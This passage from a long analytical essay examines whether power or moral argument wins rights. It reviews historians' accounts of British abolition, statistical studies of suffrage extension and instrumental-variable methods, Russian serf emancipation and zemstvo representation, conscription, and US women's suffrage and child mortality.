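A comparison can also use numbers. Harris (2021), in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, scored movements including antislavery, children's rights, Fair Trade, prisoners' rights and the campaigns against abortion and the death penalty. Harris calculated Spearman's rank correlations between some of the scores. This method ranks the movements on each of two measures and checks how closely the two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. A researcher using this method has to judge only that antislavery was more successful than Fair Trade,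 not how much more.

Success was positively correlated with tactics meant to educate people or change their attitudes. The antislavery, children's rights and European anti-death-penalty movements put a large share of their resources into such tactics, while the less successful American movements against abortion and for prisoners' rights put in a smaller share. Success was negatively correlated with campaigns aimed at companies.

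The first result somewhat supports the idea that allies' moral arguments bring recognition. But Harris notes that these tactics might have worked by mobilizing people who already agreed, without changing many minds. The published correlations relate tactics to outcomes and don't measure the power of the people a movement was trying to help, so they can't show whether more power would have helped those people more than better arguments did.

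Harris attached several warnings. The 43 measures can be paired in 903 ways. If no two measures were really related, testing every pair at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce about 45 "significant" results. Harris didn't test every pair, and left out some significant correlations that seemed especially misleading because of known confounders or problems of method. Those omissions may have been wise, but they make it harder to judge how many of the remaining results are due to chance.

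Harris also had only ten movements to compare. With a sample that small, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the test would miss many real relationships. Harris therefore did not treat a non-significant result as evidence that two things were unrelated. Harris also already knew how the movements had turned out when assigning the scores, which can influence judgments about what a movement did well. Harris used the statistics as one aid to thinking, not as the main basis for the recommendations.

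Harris (2019) argues in *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?* that patterns across several movements deserve more trust than an explanation of any single one. After a century of research, historians still disagree about which causes of the First World War mattered most. British abolition is one of the best-studied reforms in history, but scholars who accept the same dates also explain it in very different ways.

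### British abolition: one chronology, several causes

The main events look like this, with the revolts, the campaigns and the economic record side by side:

| Date | Revolts by enslaved people | Campaigns and Parliament | Economy and war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1787–88 | | Abolitionists found a national society and organize mass petitions | By some estimates, slavery and the slave trade bring in about 5 percent of national income |
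| 1791–92 | Revolt begins in Saint-Domingue, later Haiti | Parliament rejects abolition; new petitions and a sugar boycott follow; the Lords block a second attempt | The revolt damages French sugar production and raises British planters' profits |
| 1804 | Haiti becomes independent | | Britain is at war with Napoleon |
| 1806–07 | | Parliament bans the supply of slaves to foreign powers, then the whole British slave trade | Low sugar prices reduce planters' demand for new slaves |
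| 1831–32 | Largest revolt in the history of the British colonies, in Jamaica | Support for immediate emancipation surges; the Reform Act halves the proslavery bloc in Parliament | |
| 1833 | | Parliament passes emancipation | Slave owners receive compensation equal to about 40 percent of the national budget |

Baker's main evidence that enslaved people influenced the reforms is how soon the reforms followed the revolts. Fear of revolt could also plausibly have led to a ban on the trade in particular, because many people at the time believed that captives brought from Africa were more likely to rebel than people born into slavery.

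However, the revolt in Saint-Domingue at first made abolition less likely. Opponents blamed abolitionists for giving slaves ideas of rebellion, and British planters profited from their French rivals' losses. Britain sent troops to seize the colony, but disease and fighting destroyed much of the force. Anyone who attributes the act of 1807 to fear of another Haiti has to explain why it came sixteen years after the revolt began. Part of Baker's explanation is that the war changed the politics, because supporting abolition became patriotic in Britain once Napoleon was trying to restore slavery in the colony.

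The Jamaican revolt is closer in time to the reform that followed, but it may not have worked through fear. The authorities suppressed it quickly, and their supporters then took revenge on white missionaries, which gave abolitionists in Britain a powerful story. To the extent that this story moved people, the revolt helped by arousing sympathy, partly for the missionaries, rather than by showing that the enslaved could win.

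Riots in Britain had helped to force the Reform Act through the House of Lords, and Baker suggests that the lords then had good reason to fear blocking a second popular bill, the one for emancipation, so soon afterwards. If so, power was important to emancipation, but it belonged to British crowds.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that the West Indian colonies were in decline after American independence and that British industry had less and less use for their protected and expensive sugar. In his view, the humanitarians could win because important economic interests no longer opposed them. Low sugar prices in the years before 1807 fit this economic explanation.

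Baker objects that emancipation passed just after the planters had lost many of their seats, which suggests that they had been blocking it rather than hoping for compensation. This is a good objection to the theory that planters wanted the government to buy them out, but a weaker one to Williams, who could reply that planters resisted to the end while manufacturers and merchants abandoned them.

Seymour Drescher disputed the evidence of economic decline in *Econocide* (1977), using trade figures to argue that the British slave colonies were as valuable to Britain just before 1807 as they had ever been, and that abolition damaged a flourishing business. He saw low sugar prices as a temporary problem, not a sign of long decline. Drescher attributed abolition mainly to popular mobilization, which was much greater in Britain than in other slave-trading countries. The petitions fit this explanation,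 though not perfectly, since the great petition drives of 1788 and 1792 both failed.

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape look beyond 1807 to Britain's sixty-year effort to suppress other countries' slave trades. They observe that states almost never pursue moral goals abroad when it means serious losses of income, lives or security. The United States, for example, withdrew from Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers. Britain's campaign was an expensive exception. At its height, around 1850, it occupied more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution. Over the century the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people.

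Kaufmann and Pape explain this by religion and the balance of votes in Parliament. The most committed abolitionists were Protestants who wanted to cleanse their own country of sin more than they wanted to extend equal concern to all human beings. They were a minority, but governments with narrow majorities needed their support and acted against the slave trade to get it. Like Drescher, Kaufmann and Pape treat moral conviction as essential. But he emphasizes how popular it was, while they emphasize the bargaining position of those who held it.

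The naval campaign is hard to explain by fear of revolt. Africans on a ship bound for Brazil had no way of harming Britain, so their power can't explain why Britain sent warships to free them. Self-interest remains a possible explanation, because once British planters could no longer import slaves, they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same restriction. Given the campaign's high cost, Britain as a whole probably didn't profit, but a lobby can gain from a policy that makes its country poorer.

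British abolition also fits poorly with Baker's suggestion that values change after the law. The mass campaign began nineteen years before the ban on the trade and three years before the revolt in Saint-Domingue. But values alone were not enough. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, discusses people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing. Brown stresses the difference between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it. An explanation of abolition therefore has to account for why people came to feel compelled to act after 1787, and earlier inaction doesn't show that nobody cared.

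### What ministers' papers could settle

Records of how the decisions were made might separate these explanations, which more dates won't do. If fear led the cabinet to emancipation, ministers should have written in their private letters from 1832 and 1833 about the cost of garrisons and the chance of another revolt. If Williams is right, they should have written about sugar prices and the demands of manufacturers. If Drescher is right, they should have been counting petitions and worrying about the promises that candidates had made to voters. If Kaufmann and Pape are right, they should have been counting the religious members whose votes kept the government in office.

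Exact dates would also help. If a detailed plan for emancipation existed before news of the Jamaican revolt reached London, then the revolt did not prompt the plan, though it might have hastened the act. If ministers had rejected such plans until the news arrived and then changed their minds within weeks, the case that fear moved them would be much stronger.

Public speeches are less useful because speakers may hide their motives. The abolitionist lawyer James Stephen persuaded the politician William Wilberforce to present the 1806 ban on supplying slaves to foreign powers as a way to hurt France. Abolitionists deliberately avoided emphasizing that the ban would end perhaps two-thirds of the British slave trade. A historian who read only the speeches would conclude that the law was about winning the war. A historian could just as easily mistake a moral justification for the real motive, since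 European governments later used antislavery to justify conquests in Africa and Asia.

The same caution applies to one of Baker's American examples. Abraham Lincoln described the Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 as a necessary war measure, and Baker treats this as evidence of Lincoln's motive. But Lincoln's legal authority to free slaves in the rebelling states depended on the president's war powers, so he had reason to use those words whatever his motive. Private letters in which he weighed the military benefits would be better evidence.

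Even frank letters can't show what ministers would have done without a revolt, since people often don't know what would have changed their minds. A comparison within the empire could help. The act of 1833 did not cover India, where Britain withdrew legal support from slavery only in 1843. Baker's account of that later decision mentions no revolt. It cites continued campaigning in Britain, weaker opposition, and a method that spared taxpayers another round of compensation. If ministers' papers showed fear in 1833 but only petitions and concern about cost in 1843, the revolt in Jamaica would look important to the first decision but not necessary for the second.

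## Statistical tests of whether threats win rights

Researchers test whether threats usually win rights by comparing many decisions that rulers made under stronger and weaker threats. Ministers' private papers might explain one decision, but they can't show a general pattern. Nearly all of these statistical studies are about the vote, because suffrage laws have dates and researchers can count the people each law enfranchised.

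Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) draws on the widest collection of laws extending suffrage, covering the whole world since the first representative institutions. For each country and year, Przeworski and his collaborators recorded whether a reform gave the vote to new classes, to women or to both. The statistical analysis leaves out countries whose regions set different voting rules, including the United States.

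Przeworski concluded that the poorer classes won the vote by threatening revolution. Political parties then organized the new voters and treated women's suffrage as a way to win elections. A party that expected women's support could gain from it only once the law let women vote, so women did not already have this power.

The class result rests on weaker evidence than the size of the collection suggests. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) point out that Przeworski measured the threat of revolution by riots and strikes, and could test its effect only for the years after the First World War. By then, many European countries had already given poorer men the vote. They add that, to keep as many cases as possible, Przeworski mainly looked at how unrest and reform varied together, without controlling for other causes.

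Extensions are also rare, so a few unusual cases can change a result. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) reused Przeworski's data and found 47 extensions to poorer men in 1,371 country-years, or about 3 percent. A country-year is one country observed for one year.

### Why a riot before a reform proves little

When a riot comes shortly before a reform, it may have forced the reform, or something else, such as a bad harvest, may have caused both. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues add that the supposed cause is the *threat* of revolution, which nobody can observe directly. Riots are an imperfect measure of that threat, because rulers may grant a reform before anyone riots or may not be frightened by a large riot.

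The prospect of reform can also encourage protest. Dower and colleagues cite the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who observed that popular protest in Latin America often came when democratization was well underway and protesting had become less risky. In such cases, the protest would precede the final reform but would not have started the process.

Dower and colleagues also point out that rulers frightened by a crisis are more likely to extend the vote, but also more likely to hand out money or send in troops. Testing whether powerful groups gain more rights requires knowing how often each group threatened its rulers in the years before the reform, not just whether it was doing so at the time.

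### How an instrument works

Researchers try to solve these problems by finding something that changed the level of threat for reasons unrelated to reform. This is called an *instrument*, and it must affect reform only through its effect on the threat.

Suppose a school wants to know whether tutoring raises exam marks. Comparing tutored pupils with the rest would be misleading, because keen pupils are more likely to seek tutoring. So the school draws lots for free tutoring. Some winners never turn up and some losers pay for a tutor, so 60 percent of winners and 20 percent of losers get tutoring. The winners average 62 marks and the losers 58.

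Winning the lottery therefore raised marks by 4 and raised the share of pupils with a tutor by 0.4. If the lottery affected marks only through tutoring, then tutoring was worth

4 / 0.4 = 10 marks

to the pupils whose attendance depended on the draw. The calculation says nothing about pupils who would have found a tutor anyway, or about those who would never have gone.

Suppose the winners also received a laptop, which raised their marks by 1. Then only 3 of the 4 marks came from tutoring, and its true effect was 3 / 0.4 = 7.5. The extra mark from the laptop is also divided by 0.4, so it produces an error of 2.5. If the lottery had changed attendance by only 0.04, the same mark would have produced an error of 25. An instrument that barely affects the supposed cause is called *weak*, and it can turn a small effect from something else, such as the laptop, into a large false result.

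Riots aren't assigned at random, so researchers look for substitutes for random assignment in geography, weather and old institutions. They can test how well a substitute predicts where riots happen, but they can't directly test whether it also affects rights in other ways, so they have to argue that it doesn't.

One substitute is drought. Aidt and Leon (2014), in *The Democratic Window of Opportunity*, found that droughts in sub-Saharan Africa led to riots and that these riots led to moves toward democracy. For the years from 1990 to 2007, Aidt and colleagues estimated that the riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. The great advantage of using drought is that rainfall doesn't depend on politics. But a drought can also empty the treasury or make a government depend on foreign donors who want elections, and either could lead to democratic change without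 riots.

### Revolutions in neighboring countries

Aidt and Jensen looked for changes in the threat of revolution that did not come from a country's own politics. A revolution in Paris gives a foreign king and his opponents evidence about whether a revolt could succeed. In March 1848 the king of Denmark hastily promised reforms to the crowd outside the palace after seeing revolution spread across central Europe.

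Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938. An event qualified only if at least two armed groups with substantial popular support controlled important parts of the state for a month or more. In their main analysis, they use the 16 major events and follow male suffrage in 12 western European countries.

One additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of almost 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. Because suffrage extensions tend to last, the estimated long-run increase was about 30 percentage points. The odds of a major suffrage reform that year were also 75 percent higher with an additional revolution. If the chance of reform in an ordinary year is 3 percent, that would raise it to about 5 percent.

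Nearby revolutions had larger effects than distant ones. One version of the estimates implies that a revolution in a capital 500 kilometers away added about 2.4 percentage points to the share of men with the vote, while one 1,500 kilometers away added about 0.5. The reforms are unlikely to have set off the revolutions, because in the waves of 1820, 1830 and 1848 the revolutions came first everywhere except Switzerland.

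These figures measure the effect of threat only if foreign revolutions influenced suffrage solely by changing how likely a revolution seemed at home. But news of a revolution also spreads the revolutionaries' arguments, which might have persuaded ministers in other countries. Aidt and Jensen tried to allow for this by counting each country's influential liberal writers, at home and in exile, and their result hardly changed. The count is a crude measure of persuasion, though, because it shows how many people were making liberal arguments, not how many ministers accepted them.

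It is also hard to separate the effect of the 1848 revolutions from that of anything else that happened that year, because nearly every country in the sample was exposed to them at once. Fixed differences between countries and between years account for 98 percent of the variation in the simplest measure of threat, and for 87 percent in a measure that gives nearby revolutions more weight. After controlling for each year, the weighted measure still predicted wider suffrage, but the estimate was less precise.

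Aidt and Jensen also calculated that hidden causes would have to be 2.5 to 5.9 times as strong as the causes they had measured, such as income, schooling and war, to explain the whole result. Hidden causes similar to the measured ones are therefore unlikely to explain all of it, but the appeal of liberal ideas might, because it may have mattered far more than schooling.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

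Studying a single reform avoids comparisons between countries such as Denmark and Spain. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) examines the British Reform Act of 1832, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to fear of revolution.

In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began a wave of riots named after the mythical Captain Swing, whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers and landowners. Over the following months, rioters burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines across much of southern and eastern England. The timing is useful to researchers because one general election took place just before most of the riots and another just after them. The second, in 1831, was effectively a referendum on parliamentary reform.

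Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. They tested whether constituencies with more riots nearby elected more Whigs, the party that favored reform (they counted the few Radicals as Whigs). After adjusting for earlier voting and other local differences, they found that each additional riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats. This association accounts for about half of the party's rise from 43 percent of English seats in 1830 to 57 percent in 1831.

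The riots may have been more common in places that were already turning toward the Whigs, or away from them. As an instrument, Aidt and Franck therefore used the walking time from Sevenoaks, the village where the first riots broke out. The unrest had spread along the roads, as laborers saw or heard about riots nearby and started their own. Each additional day's walk from Sevenoaks went with about 1.03 fewer riots near a constituency and a Whig share 2.60 points lower. As in the tutoring example, dividing one by the other gives the effect of a riot:

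2.60 / 1.03 ≈ 2.5 percentage points.

This is about five times the simple estimate. If it is correct, the riots were large enough to give the Whigs their secure majority.

Aidt and Franck assume that distance from Sevenoaks affected the 1831 vote only through the riots. Sevenoaks is close to London, so they controlled for each constituency's links to the capital, including newspaper circulation. They also controlled for the type of local farming and ran the same analysis on the 1830 election. If places near Sevenoaks had already been friendlier to reform, distance should have predicted that result too, but it didn't.

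This check rules out lasting differences between regions, but not something else that happened between the two elections and had more influence near Kent, such as excitement about the French revolution of July 1830. The instrument also became much weaker when Aidt and Franck controlled for latitude and longitude. A standard measure of its strength fell from 15.2 to 2.8, and researchers usually want at least 10. A test designed for weak instruments still found an effect of the riots, but such a test can't detect whether the instrument is related to the election results in some way other than through the riots.

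*Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (Saiegh 2024) reanalyzes Aidt and Franck's study and disputes its main conclusions. Saiegh attributes the gap between the simple and instrumental-variable estimates to two things that Aidt and Franck ignored. The effect of an additional riot may depend on how many a district has already had, and constituencies may respond differently. According to Saiegh, the evidence supports neither the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the act nor the claim that fear of revolution moved the voters.

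The objection about fear is more damaging to the power claim. Election returns show how people voted, but not why. A shopkeeper who saw haystacks burning might have feared a revolution, but he might also have pitied the laborers or blamed the Tory government for their poverty.

A later paper by Aidt and Franck, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, also gives riots a smaller role at another stage of the reform. It examines the vote of 22 March 1831, when the House of Commons approved the bill in principle by 302 votes to 301. Riots in the countryside had no detectable influence on members' votes. Violence in towns had some, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more, and some members supported the bill because their areas would gain seats. Because the majority was only one, even a small influence from urban violence could have been decisive.

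Financial markets offer a different kind of evidence. Aidt and Franck cite research by Dasgupta and Ziblatt, who found that the interest rate on British government bonds rose before the 1832 act and fell immediately after it passed. This would be expected if investors thought that reform had prevented a revolution, though they may merely have welcomed the end of a political crisis. But an earlier draft by Aidt and Franck cites a study by Turner and Zhan in which the London stock market reacted badly to the bill for the next extension, in 1867, which would be surprising if investors believed that the bill was saving them from revolution.

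The 1832 act roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, by admitting people with enough property. The farm laborers who rioted still could not vote. If the riots did lead to the act's passage, as Aidt and Franck believe, the rioters won the vote for people who were better off and whom the existing voters found less alarming.

### Russian peasants who rebelled more and got less

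None of this tests the most surprising prediction of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, that more constant threats bring fewer political rights. The prediction needs a better test than their German example, which Przeworski doubts. He calls their reasons for discounting Germany's broad male suffrage ad hoc and cites Lindert's finding that the country's insurance programs redistributed very little.

Dower and colleagues studied the Russian reforms of the 1860s. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created the *zemstvo*, an elected local assembly that could raise taxes and spend them on schools, health care and other services. The law gave each district a fixed number of seats for rural landowners, urban property owners and peasant communities. Across the 365 districts in the study, peasants received an average of 41 percent of the seats, but their share ranged from 15 to 69 percent. These seats had practical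 value. Districts where peasants had more of them later taxed the nobility more and spent more on public services.

To measure how often the peasants had been a threat, Dower and colleagues used a chronicle of disturbances that Soviet historians compiled from the archives. For each district, they calculated the share of years from 1851 to 1863 with at least one disturbance. The average was about 30 percent, or roughly four of the thirteen years.

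Districts with more frequent unrest got fewer peasant seats. In a simple comparison, the peasants' share of seats was only about one percentage point lower in a fairly turbulent district (at the 75th percentile of unrest) than in a fairly quiet one (at the 25th). But the chronicle must have missed many disturbances and included some that worried nobody, and such random errors make a relationship look weaker than it is.

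Dower and colleagues therefore used two instruments. One was the proportion of serfs in the district's population in 1858. Serfs lived on private estates, whose locations depended partly on which land earlier rulers had granted to nobles in return for military service. Districts with more serfs had more unrest. Using this instrument, they estimated that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of unrest lowered the peasants' share from 48.3 to 38.5 percent.

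The other instrument was *religious polarization*, which is highest where two faiths have equal numbers of followers. The Russian state relied on religious leaders to keep order, and this worked less well where faiths competed. Polarization is a much weaker instrument than serfdom and its estimates are less precise, but they are similar in size to those from serfdom. The two instruments are almost unrelated after controlling for location, soil and population, so their agreement gives the result some additional support.

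Individual districts fit the pattern too. In Solikamsk, which had a history of large peasant protests, the authorities gave the gentry more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. In two districts of Kazan province with similar numbers of nobles, officials regarded the few disturbances as misunderstandings and let the peasants dominate the assembly.

### Did serfdom affect seats in other ways?

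The instrumental estimate of the effect of unrest is ten times the simple one. If random recording errors were the only reason, about nine-tenths of the recorded differences in unrest between otherwise similar districts would have to be noise. That much noise is possible in an old chronicle of rural protest, but it would be a lot. Dower and colleagues mention that the gap may also arise partly because the errors were not random, or because the instrument measures the effect in an unusual set of districts. The estimate would also be larger if the instrument affected the outcome through something other than unrest.

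Serfdom could have affected peasants' representation in several ways other than through unrest. For example, officials worried that peasants were too illiterate and inexperienced to govern, and might have worried most about former serfs. Dower and colleagues reply that the government saw the peasantry as a single mass, and they show that the estimate is slightly larger after controlling for the number of rural schools.

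Land is a more serious concern. The government based seats partly on property, and in districts with many serfs, many peasants lived on nobles' estates. Landowners there might have received more seats under the general formula even without any peasant unrest. The main estimates control for population, which closely tracked rural property, but not for how much land the nobles owned. The result holds in a further check that accounts for the size of the plots that the emancipation law set for former serfs. This helps, but plot size is not a direct measure of how much land the nobles owned.

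Religious polarization has a similar weakness, because the state might have preferred to give seats to Orthodox peasants. When Dower and colleagues controlled for the Orthodox share of the population, the estimated effect of unrest grew but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A formal test found no conflict between the two instruments, but it can detect only disagreement, so it would miss the problem if both instruments biased the estimate in the same direction.

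Detailed records of the State Council's deliberations on the seats have not survived, so ministers' papers can't show whether unrest affected the allocation, and the evidence has to be statistical. Dower and colleagues think it likely that officials had police reports on unrest and that they adjusted some districts' seats in response.

### The schools that fit no existing model

Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts that peasants who cause more unrest will get fewer seats, but only because the elite has to keep providing them with benefits anyway. Dower and colleagues tested whether the elite did provide these benefits, using the number of rural schools each district gained between 1860 and 1880.

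Sixteen of the fifty provinces of European Russia didn't receive assemblies in 1864. Peasants there could win concessions only by threatening revolt, so more unrest should have led to more schools. The effect should have been weaker in the provinces with assemblies, because the more rebellious peasants also had fewer seats to bargain with.

The results were the opposite. The estimates imply that, in districts with assemblies, one additional year of unrest in every five went with about 0.04 fewer new schools per thousand rural people, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In districts without assemblies, it went with about 0.18 fewer, compared with an average gain of 0.27 across all districts. So where peasants had only the threat of revolt, the more rebellious districts seem to have gained far fewer schools.

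Schools are only one possible concession to peasants, and the districts without assemblies were unusual, with many in the western borderlands, where the state distrusted the Polish nobility. Dower and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed for spending on other services and when they left out the most remote regions. They concluded that no existing model explained the results for both seats and schools.

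They suggest that officials may have feared giving rebels access to government institutions, especially as unrest had risen after the emancipation of 1861. Paine's model of power-sharing has a similar logic. They find this fear a more plausible explanation than a wish to punish rebellious districts, since a state that wanted to look tough had little reason to create elected assemblies at all. Another possibility is that the central government, which paid for the troops, gave local landowners more control so that the landowners would keep the peace themselves.

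In all of these explanations, power hurts the people who have it, at least up to a point. When Dower and colleagues allowed the effect to vary with the level of unrest, it was negative in all but the most turbulent fifth of districts. That leaves open whether peasants who were dangerous enough could have avoided this harm.

### Conscripts and the vote

Ticchi and Vindigni argue that elites extended the vote to make conscripts fight hard. Ingesson and colleagues tested whether conscription led governments to extend the vote. They combined Przeworski's suffrage data with records of how countries recruited their armies from 1817 to about 2000.

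Conscription might lead governments to extend the vote in two ways. Conscripts might be a threat, because they are numerous and know how to fight. That threat should be greatest just after a war, when soldiers are no longer fighting a foreign enemy and have not yet gone home, so extensions of the vote should come then. Or governments might offer the vote in exchange for service, because citizens would not otherwise accept a law that forced them to risk their lives. In that case, extensions should come during the war, while the soldiers are making the sacrifice.

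Conscription made extensions of male suffrage more likely, but only in wartime. It had no effect on votes for women, who were rarely conscripted, and no relationship with other democratic reforms, such as making governments answer to elected parliaments. This pattern fits the idea that governments gave men the vote in exchange for military service better than the idea that they feared mutiny. Such an exchange also helps explain why Przeworski found that the size of a country's armed forces made no difference to suffrage, since a large army may consist of volunteers who are already compensated with wages.

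Such an exchange can still reflect the soldiers' power, but Ingesson and colleagues describe it partly as a response to the perceived injustice of sending men to fight for a state that gives them no say. A government that acts for that reason treats the soldiers' claims as legitimate, which is closer to moral recognition than anything in the threat models. The statistics can't separate the two motives because both are strongest during a war.

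### The kind of power matters

The studies also differ in whether the people who had the power were the ones who gained the rights:

| Study | Whose power varied | Who gained or lost | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidt and Jensen | Revolutionaries abroad, and by inference the discontented at home | Men without the vote | More suffrage |
| Aidt and Franck | Farm laborers | Mostly the propertied middle class | More support for reform |
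| Dower and colleagues | Peasants | The same peasants | Fewer seats |
| Ingesson and colleagues | Men liable for military service | Men without the vote, many of them liable to serve | More suffrage in wartime only |

The evidence suggests that threats helped some poorer men get the vote. A sudden alarm, such as a revolution in a neighboring country, seems to have made reform more likely. A long record of unrest seems to have had the opposite effect in Russia, the one place where researchers measured the power and political gains of the same people district by district. The claim that power wins rights is therefore too simple even for the vote, the right these theories were built to explain.

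All of these cases involve human beings seeking political rights. As with slavery, the rulers already knew that these people could suffer, so the figures can't show whether power matters more than evidence of sentience. The figures also don't measure concern. A Russian official who gave peaceful peasants a majority in the assembly may have cared no more about their welfare than one who packed the assembly with nobles.

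## Statistical tests of whether rights bring power

A right can make its holders more powerful. Freed laborers can leave a bad employer, and new voters can remove a politician who ignores them. This effect is one source of the endogeneity problem, and the size of the resulting error depends on how much power recognition adds.

### How large the error can be

Suppose a researcher gives each of many groups a score for recognition, *R*, and another for power, *P*, both measured from the average. The true relationships are

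*R* = *aP* + *u*

*P* = *bR* + *v*

Here *a* is the effect of one unit of power on recognition, and *b* is the effect of one unit of recognition on power. Everything else that affects recognition, such as a religious revival, goes into *u*. Everything else that affects power, such as a labor shortage, goes into *v*. Assume that *u* and *v* are independent and vary equally, and that *ab* is less than 1, so that the feedback dies out. Solving the two equations gives

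*R* = (*u* + *av*) / (1 − *ab*)

*P* = (*bu* + *v*) / (1 − *ab*)

The researcher plots recognition against power and draws the best-fitting line. Its slope is the covariance of *R* and *P* divided by the variance of *P*, which works out as

slope = (*a* + *b*) / (1 + *b*²).

If power has no effect at all (*a* = 0) and *b* is 0.5, the slope is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. The researcher would report that each extra unit of power brings 0.4 units of recognition, when in fact it brings none. Other combinations produce the same slope:

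| True effect of power on recognition (*a*) | True effect of recognition on power (*b*) | Slope the researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Adding more groups would not help, because the estimated slope would only get closer to 0.4. A researcher who knew that *u* and *v* varied equally could tell the first three rows apart by the spread of the two scores, but nobody knows that about real societies. In the last row the slope is still positive even though power reduces recognition, as frequent unrest seems to have reduced Russian peasants' seats in the zemstvo.

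An instrument avoids this problem. If something raises *v* by one unit without changing *u*, power rises by 1 / (1 − *ab*) and recognition by *a* / (1 − *ab*), so dividing the change in recognition by the change in power gives *a*. Likewise, an event that changes a group's recognition for reasons unrelated to its power can be used to estimate *b*. Legal reforms are the obvious candidates, particularly those that reached some people and not their neighbors.

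### The freeing of the Russian serfs

Tsar Alexander II's emancipation of 1861 changed the position of only about half of Russia's peasants, the serfs on nobles' estates. Nearly all the others lived on state land and had enjoyed more freedom since reforms of 1837–41. In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015) used this division to study how emancipation affected unrest. They took 3,615 disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871 from a chronicle compiled by Soviet historians, and compared the change in unrest among serfs with the change among other peasants. A bad harvest or a nervous police force should have raised the count for both groups, so the comparison removes much of the error from such causes.

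The most common disturbances were refusals, in which peasants would not work for the landlord, pay dues or accept the terms of their liberation. In 1861 and 1862 refusals among former serfs were 720 percent above their level in the previous decade, while refusals among other peasants did not change significantly. The difference was about 8.4 additional refusals and about two additional cases of theft or violence per province per year. In Chernigov province more than 26,000 peasants protested, and armed villagers attacked the troops who came to stop them.

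Some of the increase could reflect better records, because the Ministry of Internal Affairs began reporting to the tsar more often in 1858. When Finkel and colleagues compared 1861–62 with only the three years before, the estimated rise in refusals was about a fifth smaller but still very large.

Alexander II meant emancipation to prevent revolt. In 1856 he told Moscow's nobles that serfdom should be abolished from above, before the serfs forced its abolition from below. But the terms disappointed the serfs. They gained personal freedom at once, but they had to pay for fields they already considered their own, usually over 49 years, and could buy them only if the landlord agreed. Landlords drew up the charters that fixed each village's land and payments, and many kept the best soil. At the start of 1863, about half of the 73,195 charters in force had no peasant signature. Of 387 disturbances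 over liberation, 350 were about its terms. Some peasants concluded that the emancipation manifesto was a forgery and waited for the real one.

Finkel and Gehlbach (2018), in *The Tocqueville Paradox*, turn this explanation into a model in which people judge a reform both by what they had before and by what the ruler promised. Suppose a reform promises peasants half of 100 acres. The state controls 20 acres and hands over 10 as promised. Local landlords control the other 80 and should hand over 40, but hand over only 8. The peasants have gained 18 acres and are 32 short. If a missing acre has a weight of 0.7 in their minds and a gained acre 0.3, their grievance is

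0.7 × 32 − 0.3 × 18 = 17,

compared with zero if nobody had promised anything. Had the landlords handed over 32 acres, it would have been −7. People can therefore become better off and more rebellious at the same time. In the model, when local elites control most of the reform, a more ambitious promise extracts more land from them and also makes rebellion more likely.

### More unrest is not the same as more power

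The disturbances do not by themselves show that a right brought power, because a riot requires a motive as well as the ability to riot. People who begin to riot may have become angrier rather than more powerful.

Finkel and colleagues consider it least likely that unrest surged because rebellion had become easier. The government kept its restrictions on peasants' movement because it feared a mobile population, and landowners kept most of their legal power. The army was as capable as before, and its intervention helped end the unrest. From 1863 refusals fell back to roughly their old level, although disturbances tended to be larger. New institutions of village self-government may have given peasants some more power by helping them coordinate, but the evidence that their grievances grew is much stronger.

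The zemstvo study has the same problem. It counted unrest up to 1863, so its measure of the peasants' power includes some unrest that emancipation itself caused.

An earlier reform suggests how little power legal freedom can bring. Between 1816 and 1819 the government freed the serfs of the Baltic provinces without land, and they remained completely dependent on their former lords, now as hired laborers. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2013), in an earlier draft of their study, describe how Polish rebels in 1863 tried to win over peasants in Lithuania, Belarus and part of Ukraine by promising them land without payment. The tsar's government responded by cutting peasants' land payments there by 20 percent and enlarging their plots by 18 to 24 percent. This suggests that competition for the peasants' loyalty improved their bargaining position in a way that two years of legal freedom had not.

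### Votes for women and the survival of children

Better evidence that a right can bring influence comes from women's suffrage in the United States. Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, and 29 of the 48 states had given them at least a partial vote before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it nationwide in 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) used these different dates to test whether public spending and child deaths changed when women in a state gained the vote.

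Legislators soon began to vote differently, and local spending on public health rose sharply. Scientists had only recently learned how germs spread disease, and much of the money went to door-to-door campaigns that taught families about hygiene. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year across the country. The decline was entirely in deaths from infectious diseases whose spread depends on hygiene. If growing prosperity had been the cause, one would expect deaths from other causes to have fallen too.

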